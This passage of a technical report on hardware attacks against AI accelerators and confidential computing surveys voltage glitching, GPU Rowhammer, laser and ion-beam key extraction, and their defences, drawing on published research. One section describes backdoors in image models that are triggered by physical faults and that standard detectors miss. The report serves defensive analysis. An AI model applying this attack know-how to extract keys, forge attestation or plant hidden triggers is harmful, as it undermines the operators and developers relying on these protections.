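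Metal shielding blocks emissions that would otherwise reach a distant antenna. Horvath and colleagues expect it to solve this far-field problem without changing the chip. Shielding does little against an operator who can open the server and put a probe inside the shield.

Filters in the power supply smooth out rapid changes in current, which should make measurements at the power cable less informative. But they don't hide the changes between the filter and the chip. BarraCUDA got a usable signal from between two of the capacitors that smooth the Jetson Nano's power supply. A filter inside the chip package would be harder to bypass, although the chip would still emit an electromagnetic field. None of these studies measured how much such a filter would help or cost.

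Some attackers don't need a probe, because software can read a machine's performance counters or power sensors. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu et al., 2024) distinguishes these attackers from those with physical access to the hardware. Restricting the sensors, or making their readings slower and less precise, can stop another tenant or a remote intruder. It has little drawback except that engineers find it harder to monitor the machine. It does not stop the machine's owner, who can attach a separate sensor. When the BarraCUDA team reported their attack, NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which a customer renting someone else's cluster cannot do.

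## Inducing faults in AI chips and their memory

An attacker who can put a probe beside a chip to measure its emissions can also disturb the chip enough to cause faults. A fault in a security processor can give the attacker the keys that protect a model, while a fault in the model's arithmetic or memory mostly damages its output. Researchers have used faults to extract attestation keys from AMD server processors, but they have tested physical faults in neural networks mainly on small devices.

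### How a disturbance becomes an error

A chip's registers store new values each time the clock ticks. The circuits between them have to finish their work before the next tick, so

t_logic + t_setup ≤ T

where T is the time between ticks, t_logic is the time the circuits need, and t_setup is how long the result must be stable before the register stores it. Suppose T is 0.50 nanoseconds, the circuits take 0.40 and the register needs 0.05. That leaves 0.05 to spare. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If a brief voltage drop makes the circuits 20% slower, they and the register need 0.53 nanoseconds, and the register stores an old or half-finished value.

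Disturbing the clock has a similar effect, because an early tick makes T too short. An electromagnetic pulse from a nearby coil induces currents in the chip's wiring and can disrupt a small area without contact. A laser frees electric charge in the silicon, which can switch a single transistor or flip a stored bit, but the attacker usually has to open the package first.

A fault may produce a wrong number, a corrupted instruction or a skipped one. A skipped instruction is especially dangerous during secure boot, when each piece of firmware checks the signature of the next before running it. The decision often depends on one comparison, and if the chip skips it, the chip runs the attacker's firmware. That firmware then performs all the later checks, so it can approve anything.

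### Glitching AMD's security processor

AMD's server processors contain a small security processor that manages the keys of confidential virtual machines. It starts from boot code that AMD cannot update. The boot code loads a public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one stored in the processor. If the hashes match, the boot code uses the key to verify the next piece of firmware.

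In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) put their own key and firmware on the flash chip and briefly lowered the security processor's voltage while it was checking the key. Most attempts failed, but a small controller could restart the processor and try again every 3.14 seconds. The attack required access to the motherboard and about $42 of equipment.

At the best settings, 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded, depending on the processor. At those rates, an attacker would wait 27 to 41 minutes on average for a success. The paper gives average waits of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes, which do not quite match, but both ranges are under an hour. Preparing the newest of the three processors took less than four hours.

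By running their own firmware, the researchers could make the processor ignore a customer's ban on debugging, which let the host decrypt a confidential virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine still passed attestation because its measurement did not change. The researchers also extracted the secrets from which the chip derives its attestation keys, which the TEE.fail researchers did not manage on AMD. An attacker can extract these secrets at home from a processor they bought, then forge attestation reports for a machine elsewhere.

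AMD had tried to limit the damage from stolen keys by tying them to firmware versions. In simplified form, the chip calculates the secret for version v by applying a hash function H repeatedly to a starting secret:

s_v = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s₂₅₅)

Someone who has the secret for one version can calculate the secrets for older versions but not for newer ones, because the hash cannot be reversed. AMD can therefore fix a flaw, raise the version number and have customers reject the old keys. But the researchers labelled their own firmware as version 255, so the boot code gave them the starting secret. From that they could calculate the keys for every version, including versions AMD had not yet released.

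AMD acknowledged the findings but did not make an official statement. The attack worked on one processor from each of the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations, the only ones with this protection at the time. This result does not show whether later generations are vulnerable.

Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving the secret from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number. Altered firmware would then receive a secret that doesn't match any certified key. However, even updates unrelated to security would change the key. The H100 already ties its attestation key to firmware measurements, but this helps only if altered firmware cannot use the permanent identity key.

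### VoltPillager and Intel SGX

*Plundervolt* (2020) describes how software that controls the operating system could lower an Intel processor's voltage and cause errors inside an SGX TEE. Memory encryption did not prevent this because the errors occurred inside the processor, where the data is in plaintext. Intel released updates that disable this voltage control, and its attestation service now reports whether it is disabled.

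In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2020) got around the updates with a $30 circuit board. They connected two wires to the line that carries the processor's voltage requests to the regulator on the motherboard. The regulator does not authenticate these requests, so it accepted the board's too. In one test, 53 of 60 runs (88%) produced a wrong multiplication. The researchers used three PCs with Intel processors, not servers.

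One wrong result can be enough to reveal a key. Software that signs with RSA often calculates the signature separately for two secret prime numbers, p and q, and then combines the halves. If a fault spoils only the half for q, the faulty signature s′ is still correct modulo p. Anyone who knows the message m and the public exponent e can then calculate

gcd(s′ᵉ − m, pq) = p

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. For example, let p = 5, q = 11, e = 3 and m = 2. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault changes the signature to 8, then 8³ − 2 = 510. The greatest common divisor of 510 and 55 is 5, one of the secret primes.

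Chen and colleagues recovered an RSA key from a test program in this way. They also recovered the AES key from an unmodified sample program that encrypts files inside SGX. Causing a suitable fault took less than 15 seconds, and calculating the key took about two minutes.

Intel replied that opening the case is outside SGX's threat model and that it would not address the issue further. Chen and colleagues wrote on the attack's website that a fix through microcode or a new processor generation was unlikely. They advised customers who distrust their cloud provider to protect their own programs, for example by running calculations more than once.

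### Roots of trust in accelerators

Both attacks targeted CPUs, so they provide little evidence of how an accelerator would fare. However, an accelerator also starts from fixed boot code, and the cluster's owner can restart it as often as necessary, so the attack on AMD is an obvious model for attacking one. Success would depend on how the accelerator's security processor gets its power and on whether the chip detects sudden voltage changes or repeats important checks.

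Buhren and Krachenfels cite a 2020 NVIDIA patent on detecting voltage glitches, so the company has at least considered the problem. The patent does not show that any particular product contains the detector.

### Physical faults in a running model

An attacker can also disturb the model instead of the security processor. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Bhasin, Picek and others aimed electromagnetic pulses at Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a small accelerator for running trained models, without knowing the chip's internal design. About 21% of the pulses made the model misclassify its input.

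Hommes and colleagues wanted to control which wrong answer the model gave. They first planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger was a particular value in the model's intermediate results, which a physical fault could produce. Without the fault, the model classified images about as accurately as before.

The team tested small image-recognition models on microcontrollers. Electromagnetic pulses aimed at the models' internal layers produced the trigger in 5.8–20.2% of attempts, and voltage glitches did so almost every time. Whenever the trigger appeared, the model output the attacker's chosen class. In the test that targeted a single multiplication instruction, half of the first successes came within six attempts.

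Standard methods for finding backdoors performed poorly on those triggered inside the network, because most of these methods look for a trigger in the input. On a set of handwritten digits, all four methods found a backdoor triggered by an altered pixel, but only one found a backdoor triggered in the second layer. On a set of colour photographs, none found the second-layer backdoor.

The attack requires tampering with the model before deployment and practising on an identical chip. The researchers also added signals to the program marking when the target operation began, which made the fault much easier to time. Changing one chosen value would probably be much harder on a data-centre accelerator, which performs thousands of operations at once, than on a microcontroller, which runs a few instructions at a time.

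### Bit flips caused by software

Software can cause faults in memory without physical access. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge and arranges the bits in rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and the memory regularly refreshes every row to restore its charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows so often that a bit in a neighbouring row flips before the next refresh. The program can therefore change data it has no permission to write.

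Modern memory chips are designed to detect rows that a program reads unusually often and to refresh the neighbouring rows early. But they can track only a few rows at a time, so attackers also read decoy rows so that the chip tracks those instead.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The attack flipped eight bits in the four memory banks tested. A single flip reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56–80%. Error correction was off, and the attacker's program shared the GPU with the victim's.

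Four more attacks followed within about a year. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with the earlier ones. The counts in the table are from tests without error correction. "Control of the host" means that a program on the GPU gained administrator rights over the whole computer. Some attacks worked only if the host had switched off its IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can access.

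| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per GB | Result | Works with error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Loss of model accuracy | No |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host | No |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off | No |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | 72,768–377,552 | Crashes and control of the host | Yes, on the A6000 |

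NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence, and it was enough to stop the first four attacks. These GPUs appear to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which lets the memory correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip elsewhere in the group. The memory then "corrects" the wrong bit and passes on false data without a warning.

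GPUThor caused so many bit flips that some fell in the same group. In four banks on each of the four GPUs, Lin and colleagues found 387 groups with two flips and two groups with three. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error stopped the GPU until it was reset. The researchers also gained control of the host, partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, long enough for their program to use the corrupted data.

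They informed NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA asked them to wait until 25 August, when it planned to publish a security notice.

A training cluster with confidential computing is less exposed to this kind of attack than a shared graphics card. An H100 in protected mode belongs to one confidential virtual machine, so another customer cannot run a program on it. An attacker would need to get malicious code into the training job itself, for example through a software library, and such code could usually do more harm in simpler ways. The CPU's main memory is more exposed, because the host controls other programs that use the same memory modules.

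### HBM

All five GPU attacks targeted GDDR6, which sits in separate chips around the GPU. The H100 and similar accelerators have HBM inside the package, but this does not prevent Rowhammer, which flips bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory and does not need an exposed bus.

HBM cells can be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite tests of HBM2, an older generation, in which bits began to flip after about 20,000 activations of a row, compared with about 10,000 for DDR4 and 139,000 for the older DDR3. The HBM2 tests used a board that controlled the memory directly, whereas an attacker on a GPU would have to get past its caches and memory controller. According to the same paper, nobody had studied Rowhammer on HBM2e or HBM3 as of 2025, because no open test equipment existed for them.

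It is therefore unknown how easily a program could flip bits in a current accelerator's HBM. The history of GDDR6 is a reason for caution. In about a year, researchers increased flips per gigabyte on the A6000 from 16 to more than 114,000 by finding better access patterns, without any change in the memory.

### Why the position of a bit matters

The effect of a flip depends heavily on which bit it changes. A bf16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If E is the exponent and F the fraction, both read as whole numbers, an ordinary positive value is

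2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

The table shows two possible flips in a weight of 0.015625.

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0 | 01111001 | 0000000 | 0.015625 |
| Lowest fraction bit flipped | 0 | 01111001 | 0000001 | 0.015747 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 0 | 11111001 | 0000000 | 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by 0.8%, which would hardly affect a large model. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. Multiplying that weight by an input of 64 or more then gives a result too large even for the 32-bit format, so the accelerator records it as infinity.

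GPUHammer flipped the same bit in models that used FP16, another two-byte format with only five exponent bits. The flip multiplies a small weight by 65,536, turning 0.015625 into 1,024, for example, which is still enough to ruin a model's answers. Whole-number formats limit the damage, because flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by at most 128 steps. In an experiment by Breier and others, cited by Hommes and colleagues, 8-bit whole numbers did withstand single faults better than floating-point numbers.

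### What faults would do to training

None of these experiments disturbed a training run, but the arithmetic of training suggests that small errors would mostly disappear. If 1,000 copies of a model average their gradients, an error in one copy's gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its size, and later steps can correct what remains.

Averaging does little against a flip in a top exponent bit, because dividing 10³³ by 1,000 still leaves 10³⁰. Many training programs limit the overall size of the gradients by scaling them all down together. The faulty gradient would then shrink all the others to almost nothing, and the model would learn practically nothing from that step, which hardly matters in a run of many thousands of steps.

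Whether an error persists depends on where it occurs. Training commonly keeps two copies of each weight, a two-byte working copy and a more precise one. An error in the working copy lasts only until the next update replaces that copy, but one in the precise copy stays in the model and gets into the checkpoints unless further training corrects it.

An error can also persist in the optimizer's running averages, one of which usually tracks the square of each gradient. Without a limit on gradient size, a gradient above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity when squared in 32-bit arithmetic, and the average then stays infinite. The optimizer divides each update by the square root of this average, so the corresponding weight would never change again. The developer would probably not notice one frozen weight among billions, and the model's performance would hardly change.

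A fault can also ruin the whole run if it produces infinity or an invalid number in a gradient. The all-reduce passes the error to every accelerator, and one update can destroy all the weights. Developers can check for such values and skip the step, or restart from a checkpoint.

Random faults therefore let an operator do little more than sabotage a run, which the operator can already stop at any time. Giving the model a chosen hidden behaviour would require many precise changes that survive further training. An operator with that aim would do better to glitch the boot of one node and use altered firmware to control that node's gradients.

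### Sensors and duplicated checks

A voltage sensor can halt or reset a chip when the supply changes too quickly, and a clock sensor can do the same when a clock tick arrives early. The NVIDIA patent describes circuits with separate power supplies that monitor one another. Buhren and Krachenfels consider this approach promising but warn that some glitches may cause errors without triggering the detector. They also doubt that authenticating voltage requests would help, because an attacker could replace the voltage regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would not stop electromagnetic pulses.

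False alarms are a problem in a large cluster. An accelerator's power use changes sharply as it switches between calculation and communication, so the sensor has to tolerate large normal swings. If each of 10,000 accelerators had one false alarm a year, the cluster would have about 27 interruptions a day. Using the most sensitive settings only while the chip starts up, or only for its security processor, would avoid most of these interruptions.

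Repeating an important check during start-up takes little time. If a glitch skips one check with probability p, and skipping a second check needs a separate glitch with the same chance of success, the attacker skips both with probability p². On the Zen 3 processor, p was 0.00129, so a second check would raise the expected time to a successful attack from 41 minutes to about 22 days, and a third would raise it to about 46 years.

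These figures are optimistic because a single longer disturbance might skip two neighbouring checks, and an attacker could learn when each check runs. Random delays between the checks make that harder. Programmers can also represent "valid" and "invalid" with numbers that differ in many bits, so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other.

Duplicating a model's arithmetic takes far more computation. Hommes and colleagues protected their microcontroller by calculating each result twice, disguising it with a different random number each time, and comparing the two. When they tested this on the routine that copies data, it detected a fault in 21.4% of 500 attempts, and no fault went undetected. But protecting one multiplication took ten instructions instead of one, and two well-timed faults could still defeat the comparison. The team's equipment could not produce two strong pulses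 close enough together, but they name a commercial device that can.

### Protecting memory and recomputing samples

Error correction in GDDR6 takes up 6.25% of the memory and, according to Lin and colleagues, can slow the GPU. It works well against the occasional random bit flips it was designed for, but GPUThor shows that it does not reliably defend against someone who can cause thousands of them.

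Encrypted memory makes bit flips harder to exploit, because with AES-XTS one flipped bit of ciphertext garbles a whole 16-byte block. An attacker can damage the eight bf16 weights in that block but cannot choose their new values, and authentication tags would detect almost all such changes. The H100's HBM is unencrypted, so it lacks this protection. No memory protection described here can detect a fault in the chip's arithmetic.

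Developers can look for arithmetic faults by recomputing a random sample of training steps on other accelerators. If they recompute a share r of the steps and an attacker alters k steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Recomputing a random 1% of the steps adds about 1% to the cost of the run. It has a 95% chance of catching an attacker who alters 300 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one who alters a single step. The developer also has to store enough information to repeat each sampled step exactly.

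Comparing the results is hard because floating-point sums depend slightly on the order of the additions, and accelerators do not always add numbers in the same order. The developer must either force a fixed order, which can slow training, or accept small differences, which an attacker could use to hide small changes.

Accelerators that hold identical copies of the model can check for faults with less overhead by comparing hashes of their weights after each update, which exposes a bit flip in any one copy. This does not work in fully sharded training, where only one copy of each weight exists. It also cannot detect a fault in a gradient before the all-reduce, because every copy then receives the same error.

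## Probing, imaging and editing opened chips

An attacker can look for secrets in a working chip with the same equipment that chip makers' failure-analysis laboratories use to find out why chips fail. Researchers have read keys or decrypted data this way from a PC security chip, a microcontroller and several FPGAs (chips whose circuits the customer configures). No attack of this kind on the package of a data-centre AI accelerator appears to be public, so conclusions about accelerators have to be drawn from simpler chips.

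### What a laboratory can do

A chip has transistors on one face of a piece of silicon and layers of metal wiring above them. To image the circuits, the laboratory dissolves the package, polishes away one layer at a time and photographs each under a microscope. The pictures show how the circuits connect and can show the contents of memory whose bits are built into the wiring. Imaging destroys the chip and cannot recover values that exist only while the power is on.

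In microprobing, the laboratory opens the package and places a fine needle on a wire to record or change its signal while the chip is running. The best target is usually a bus, because it carries so much data. The chip can survive, although the needle can damage a thin wire or disturb a fast signal.

A focused ion beam fires charged atoms at a tiny spot. It can cut a wire or deposit metal to connect two wires, so an attacker can disconnect a sensor or bring a buried signal to the surface, where a probe needle can reach it. The chip still works if the edit is precise enough. The beam can also produce images in which a contact's brightness depends on its electric charge.

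Optical methods use the back of the chip, where there is traditionally no metal in the way and near-infrared light passes through the silicon:

- Photon-emission microscopy photographs the faint light that transistors give off when they switch.
- Optical probing measures laser light reflected from a transistor, which varies slightly with the voltage and so reveals changing signals.
- Thermal laser stimulation heats part of a memory cell, which changes the chip's current in a way that depends on the stored bit.
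- Laser logic state imaging adds a small ripple to the supply voltage. Transistors that are on reflect the ripple and those that are off do not, so the laser can read values that are standing still.

All four leave the chip working if the laser is not too strong. They are easiest on flip-chip packages, which hold the die face down. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) notes that these packages need no polishing before optical probing. AI accelerators also use flip-chip dies, with the cooler pressed against the back.

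### Tarnovsky's attack on a security chip

In *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), Tarnovsky explained how to attack processors that encrypt their memory and have a protective wire mesh. The attacker gets past the mesh, finds the bus that carries decrypted instructions to the processor, and puts needles on it. Tarnovsky had used this approach on a chip from Infineon's SLE 66 family that served as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores a PC's encryption keys.

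Accounts differ on some details. Help Net Security's *Researcher hacks security encryption chip found on millions of PCs* reports that the work took six months and that Tarnovsky removed the mesh with a rust remover. Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, puts it at about nine months. Tarnovsky wrote in his slides that getting past a mesh most likely requires ion-beam edits. According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (2010), the reverse engineering would cost about $200,000 at commercial rates.

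According to Tarnovsky's slides, the smallest features of such chips were below 220 nm, far larger than those of a current accelerator. But the weakness does not depend on feature size, because encrypting the memory could not protect data on a bus where the processor needed it in plaintext.

### Reading FPGAs with a laser

Many FPGAs load their configuration from a separate memory chip every time they start. The configuration is encrypted, and the FPGA holds the key. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, attacked a 28 nm Xilinx FPGA without preparing the chip. According to *The Unpatchable Silicon* (2021), they found the bus that carried the decrypted configuration and read the plaintext from it without the key. The optical analysis and reverse engineering took less than ten working days.

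Their microscope could only resolve details of about one micrometre, about 35 times the size in the chip's process name. That was enough because an attacker only has to separate the signal of interest from its active neighbours, not see individual features.

Optical probing requires many repeated measurements, so Xilinx gave its next generation of FPGAs a counter that can erase the key after too many restarts. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues avoided the counter by attacking a 20 nm FPGA while it was switched off. The chip stored its 256-bit key in a small battery-powered memory, which the team could read with one thermal laser scan. Finding the memory and working out which cell held which bit took about seven hours. After that, each key took less than 15 minutes to extract, and the team's software correctly recovered all seven keys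 they tried.

They estimated that renting the equipment with an operator would cost $300 an hour. At that rate, developing the attack would cost about $2,100, and each key would cost $75. Scrambling the order of the bits would add little protection, because an attacker can map 256 cells with nine scans. Eight of the scans use test keys loaded into a practice chip, chosen so that each cell goes through a different sequence of 0s and 1s. Eight keys are enough because they allow 2⁸ = 256 different sequences. The attacker can use the ninth scan as a reference.

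These results may not extend to ordinary memory on a 20 nm chip, because the cells holding the key were unusually large. They measured 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, nearly 100 times the area of ordinary memory cells made with that process. Lohrke and colleagues expected their method to work on cells down to about 2 micrometres, or 0.47 with the best available lens. Ordinary cells made with the 20 nm process are about 0.3 micrometres wide, and an accelerator's are smaller. The team also warned that the method might behave differently on FinFETs, the newer type of transistor that accelerators use. Large cells built to hold a key reliably are therefore a much more plausible target than an accelerator's caches.

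*Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) automated the reading of such keys and tested the method on three chips made with different processes.

### The RP2350 challenge and newer attacks

Raspberry Pi invited the public to extract a secret from its RP2350, an inexpensive microcontroller with defences against fault injection. *Security through Transparency*, a paper on the results, describes five attacks that caused faults with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or lasers. Another attack read the chip's permanent memory directly.

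This memory consists of antifuses. Each contains an insulating film, and the chip stores a 1 by breaking through the film with a high voltage. The damage is too small for a scanning electron microscope to show, and suppliers had advertised antifuses as almost impossible to read. Slicing through the antifuses to examine each bit of a 256-bit key would cost more than half a million dollars, according to *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025).

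Zonenberg and colleagues found a much cheaper way to read antifuse memory. They polished the chip down to the antifuses' contacts and scanned these with an ion beam. The charge drained away through broken films and built up at intact ones, so 1s and 0s differed in brightness. Working out the memory's layout took two chips and about three days. Each new target then takes a day to prepare and a few hours under the beam, and the process destroys it. A university laboratory charges about $365 an hour for the equipment and an operator, so three hours would cost about $1,100.

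Pairs of bits share a contact, so the images show only whether at least one bit in each pair is a 1. They still reveal the whole key if it is stored in one half of the memory page and the other half is empty, which Zonenberg and colleagues consider likely in many products. Filling the other half with the opposite of each key bit makes every pair look like a 1, but the team expects attackers to find a way around this defence too.

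*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (2026) uses photon emissions from a chip to narrow down where to aim a laser, then uses laser faults to turn the chip's secure debugging port back on. The emissions alone were not enough, so the researchers also had to test nearby positions to find those where a pulse changed the right bits.

| Attack | Target and process | Main equipment | Effort | Result | Chip survives |
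|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky | Infineon security chip, below 220 nm | Ion beam and needles | 6–9 months | Data on the internal bus | Yes, during probing |
| Tajik and colleagues | Xilinx FPGA, 28 nm | Laser microscope | Under 10 working days | Decrypted configuration | Yes |
| Lohrke and colleagues | Xilinx FPGA, 20 nm | Laser microscope | 7 hours, then 15 minutes per key | 256-bit key | Yes |
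| Zonenberg and colleagues | RP2350, 40 nm | Ion beam | 3 days, then just over a day per chip | Permanent memory, in pairs of bits | No |
| *Shoot on (Core)Sight* | RP2350, 40 nm | Emission camera and laser | Not stated | Access to debugging | Yes |

### Getting at an accelerator's HBM

Gu and colleagues reasonably judge that probing HBM would be difficult and probably destructive, but nobody seems to have tested this publicly. The H100's GPU die and its five HBM stacks sit side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin layer containing the wires between them. These wires run underneath the dies, where a needle cannot reach them from above. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, so a needle on one of the 5,120 lines would pick up about 0.02% of the data. To capture all of it, an attacker would need thousands of probes, or would have to make the accelerator repeat the same work thousands of times.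 A needle could also corrupt such fast signals.

The memory cells in HBM are also hard to reach, because the memory dies are stacked and the outer ones block access to the rest. Thermal laser stimulation relies on the way transistors in a static memory cell keep each other switched on or off, whereas HBM stores bits as electric charge.

*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* suggests that cooling a GPU's memory might preserve its contents through a reset. On an H100, the attacker would then have to stop the firmware from wiping the memory, or connect the memory stack to other equipment before the charge faded.

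The back of the GPU die is more exposed because it faces the cooler. With liquid cooling, the attacker has to remove the cold plate to let a laser in, and an accelerator drawing hundreds of watts would quickly overheat without the plate. Overheating is a serious obstacle to reading data during a training run, but it matters less for extracting a key, because the attacker can leave all of the chip idle except the security processor.

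Dense power delivery also interferes with laser measurements. Other circuits on the same supply add noise to the current that thermal laser stimulation measures, and large banks of capacitors make it harder to control the voltage precisely. Chip makers have begun putting power wiring on the back of some dies, which would place metal in the laser's path.

A different drawback of using several dies is that a manufacturer or supplier could plant a malicious one before the package is sealed. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that such a die could bypass a central root of trust. An altered die in an HBM stack would handle plaintext from the start. The paper considers physical attacks on multi-die AI systems realistic, but notes that most studies so far have used ordinary single chips.

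| Part of the claim that HBM is safe in its package | Basis |
|---|---|
| An interposer on the circuit board cannot reach the HBM traffic | Published package design |
| Opening the package would probably destroy the silicon | Judgement of Gu and colleagues, without a published test |
| Probing enough data lines would be too difficult | Inference from the number and speed of the lines |
| Removing the cooler would stop the attack | Plausible for a running job, untested for keys |
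| Small features keep lasers from reading memory | Supported for ordinary cells, contradicted for large key cells on FPGAs |
| The cost would exceed the value of the model | No published estimate for an AI package |

The package's resistance is probably a by-product of designing for speed. NVIDIA's engineers recall in ACM Queue that they requested the confidential-computing features late in the H100's hardware development. Researchers have had little reason to test the package, because the chips are expensive and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model. The absence of a public attack is therefore only weak evidence that one would fail.

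Encrypting HBM would remove the need to rely on the package for this purpose. *CloakLM* (2026) says the overhead would be prohibitive because an accelerator constantly reads weights from memory. This may overstate the problem, since NVIDIA already encrypts the external memory of its RTX PRO 6000. But HBM is much faster than that memory, and no published measurement settles the question.

Even if an attacker cannot probe HBM, they may be able to make the accelerator read out the memory's contents. The H100 disables its debugging port in protected mode, and *Shoot on (Core)Sight* shows that a laser can undo a similar restriction on a much simpler chip. Alternatively, the attacker can extract the accelerator's identity key and wait for a customer to send the weights.

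### What one destroyed chip is worth

Destroying a chip to get its key can be worthwhile if the key also unlocks something else. Keys that many devices share are the most valuable. For example, owners of the FPGAs that Lohrke and colleagues attacked can store the configuration key in encrypted form, but every FPGA in the family decrypts it with the same built-in key. Someone who extracted the built-in key from one device could remove this layer of protection from all of them. Even without the built-in key, an attacker could copy the encrypted key and configuration to another FPGA of the same family, which would decrypt them normally.

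If each device has its own key, an attacker who extracts the key from one chip gets only that chip's identity. Zonenberg and colleagues recommend this approach over storing valuable, long-lived secrets that many chips share, and NVIDIA gives each H100 its own identity key. However, an accelerator may also contain shared secrets, such as a key for decrypting firmware. Stealing the firmware key would not by itself let an attacker forge attestation reports, but it could let them decrypt the firmware and search it for flaws that affect every chip of that model.

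One stolen identity key can be enough to attack a training cluster. The operator could extract the key from an accelerator in a laboratory, ruining the chip, and then connect an imitation of the accelerator to a genuine confidential virtual machine. With the key, the imitation can certify a new attestation key and report any firmware the operator chooses. Asad and Grunseid state that the GPU's session keys become available only after attestation succeeds, so an accepted identity gives the imitation access to the encrypted session.

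TEE.fail forged the CPU's identity. Here the CPU and its software are genuine, so checking them more carefully would not reveal the imitation accelerator. The imitation would have to answer the driver convincingly and do its share of the training. It could pass the calculations to a real accelerator with protection switched off, where the operator could read everything, including all the model's weights in fully sharded training.

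Pairwise keys and a ban on duplicate identities would limit the damage, as they would with a forged server. A developer could also permanently exclude any accelerator that leaves the cluster. But the operator can extract the key before the job starts, when the developer has no record of the accelerator's whereabouts. NVIDIA could revoke the certificates of discarded accelerators, but it would depend on owners to report them.

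The cost of ruined chips would hardly deter a large operator. If developing the attack destroyed 20 accelerators at $30,000 each, the operator would lose $600,000, and a cluster of 10,000 would lose 0.2% of its accelerators. It is less certain whether the attack would work at all on such an advanced chip.

### Shields and coatings

An active shield is a mesh of fine wires over the circuits. The chip sends signals through the mesh and can shut down or erase its keys if a wire breaks. Tarnovsky's attack shows that a skilled person can get past such a shield, although newer meshes may be harder to defeat. A mesh on the front also doesn't protect the chip from a laser aimed at the back.

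An opaque coating on the back blocks the laser until the attacker removes it. Researchers have therefore designed active coatings, whose removal the chip can detect. Lohrke and colleagues point out that these use a lot of power and cannot protect a chip that is switched off. Ordinary light sensors are unlikely to help against thermal laser stimulation, because the laser's wavelength is too long for silicon to detect. On an accelerator, any coating would also have to conduct heat well, because it would sit between the die and its cooler.

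Lohrke and colleagues proposed hiding the signal instead, with a circuit that draws a small, random current from the battery that maintains the key. At the stronger of two settings, their scan no longer showed even the outline of the memory. They calculated that the battery could still preserve the key for 11 years, not counting the power for the noise source. They used an external noise generator, so their test demonstrates the principle rather than a finished defence. The added noise would also not stop someone from reading the key as the chip uses it.

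### Keys that exist only while the chip is on

A chip can keep its keys in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and erase them when a sensor detects tampering. An attacker then cannot recover the keys by imaging an unpowered chip. A battery-backed key, however, remains readable with the main power off, as the FPGA attack showed. Keeping the key only while the main power is on prevents this, but an attacker may be able to freeze the chip at the right moment.

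In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) halted 28 nm FPGAs by quickly lowering their supply voltage. Within a narrow voltage range, the transistors no longer have enough power to switch, but registers still hold their values. The clock stops, and so do the circuits that should detect the attack and erase the keys. The researchers then read secret bits with laser logic state imaging. They also read them by sending radio-frequency signals into the power supply and measuring how the stored values changed the response, which does not require opening the package.

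Masking does not help here, because a frozen chip exposes all the random parts of a secret at once. Mitard and colleagues discuss possible defences, but many require changes outside the chip or do not work with existing hardware.

Freezing an accelerator would also make it produce much less heat, which could make it easier to work on with the cooler removed. But HBM needs constant refreshing to keep its data, so the weights would probably fade while the keys in the registers remained. Nobody has published a test of this on an accelerator, and its power supply may prevent the quick, precise voltage drop required.

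A physically unclonable function (PUF) lets a chip derive its key from tiny manufacturing differences each time it starts, instead of storing the key. One common type uses static memory, whose cells start up as 0 or 1 depending on those differences. The resulting pattern is nearly the same at every start but differs from chip to chip. The chip erases the pattern and the key after use, so a laboratory that opens a switched-off chip finds no key to read.

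The key still has to exist while the chip uses it. *No Place to Hide* (2016), an earlier paper by Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, describes using a laser to probe a test design on an FPGA while it generated a key with a PUF. Thermal laser stimulation could in principle read the start-up pattern too, if the attacker stops the chip before the pattern is erased. The 2018 paper cites an experiment in which lowering the voltage of an Infineon smartcard stopped its clock while its memory still responded to the laser, but the experimenters extracted no data.

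## Tamper-responding enclosures and security certification

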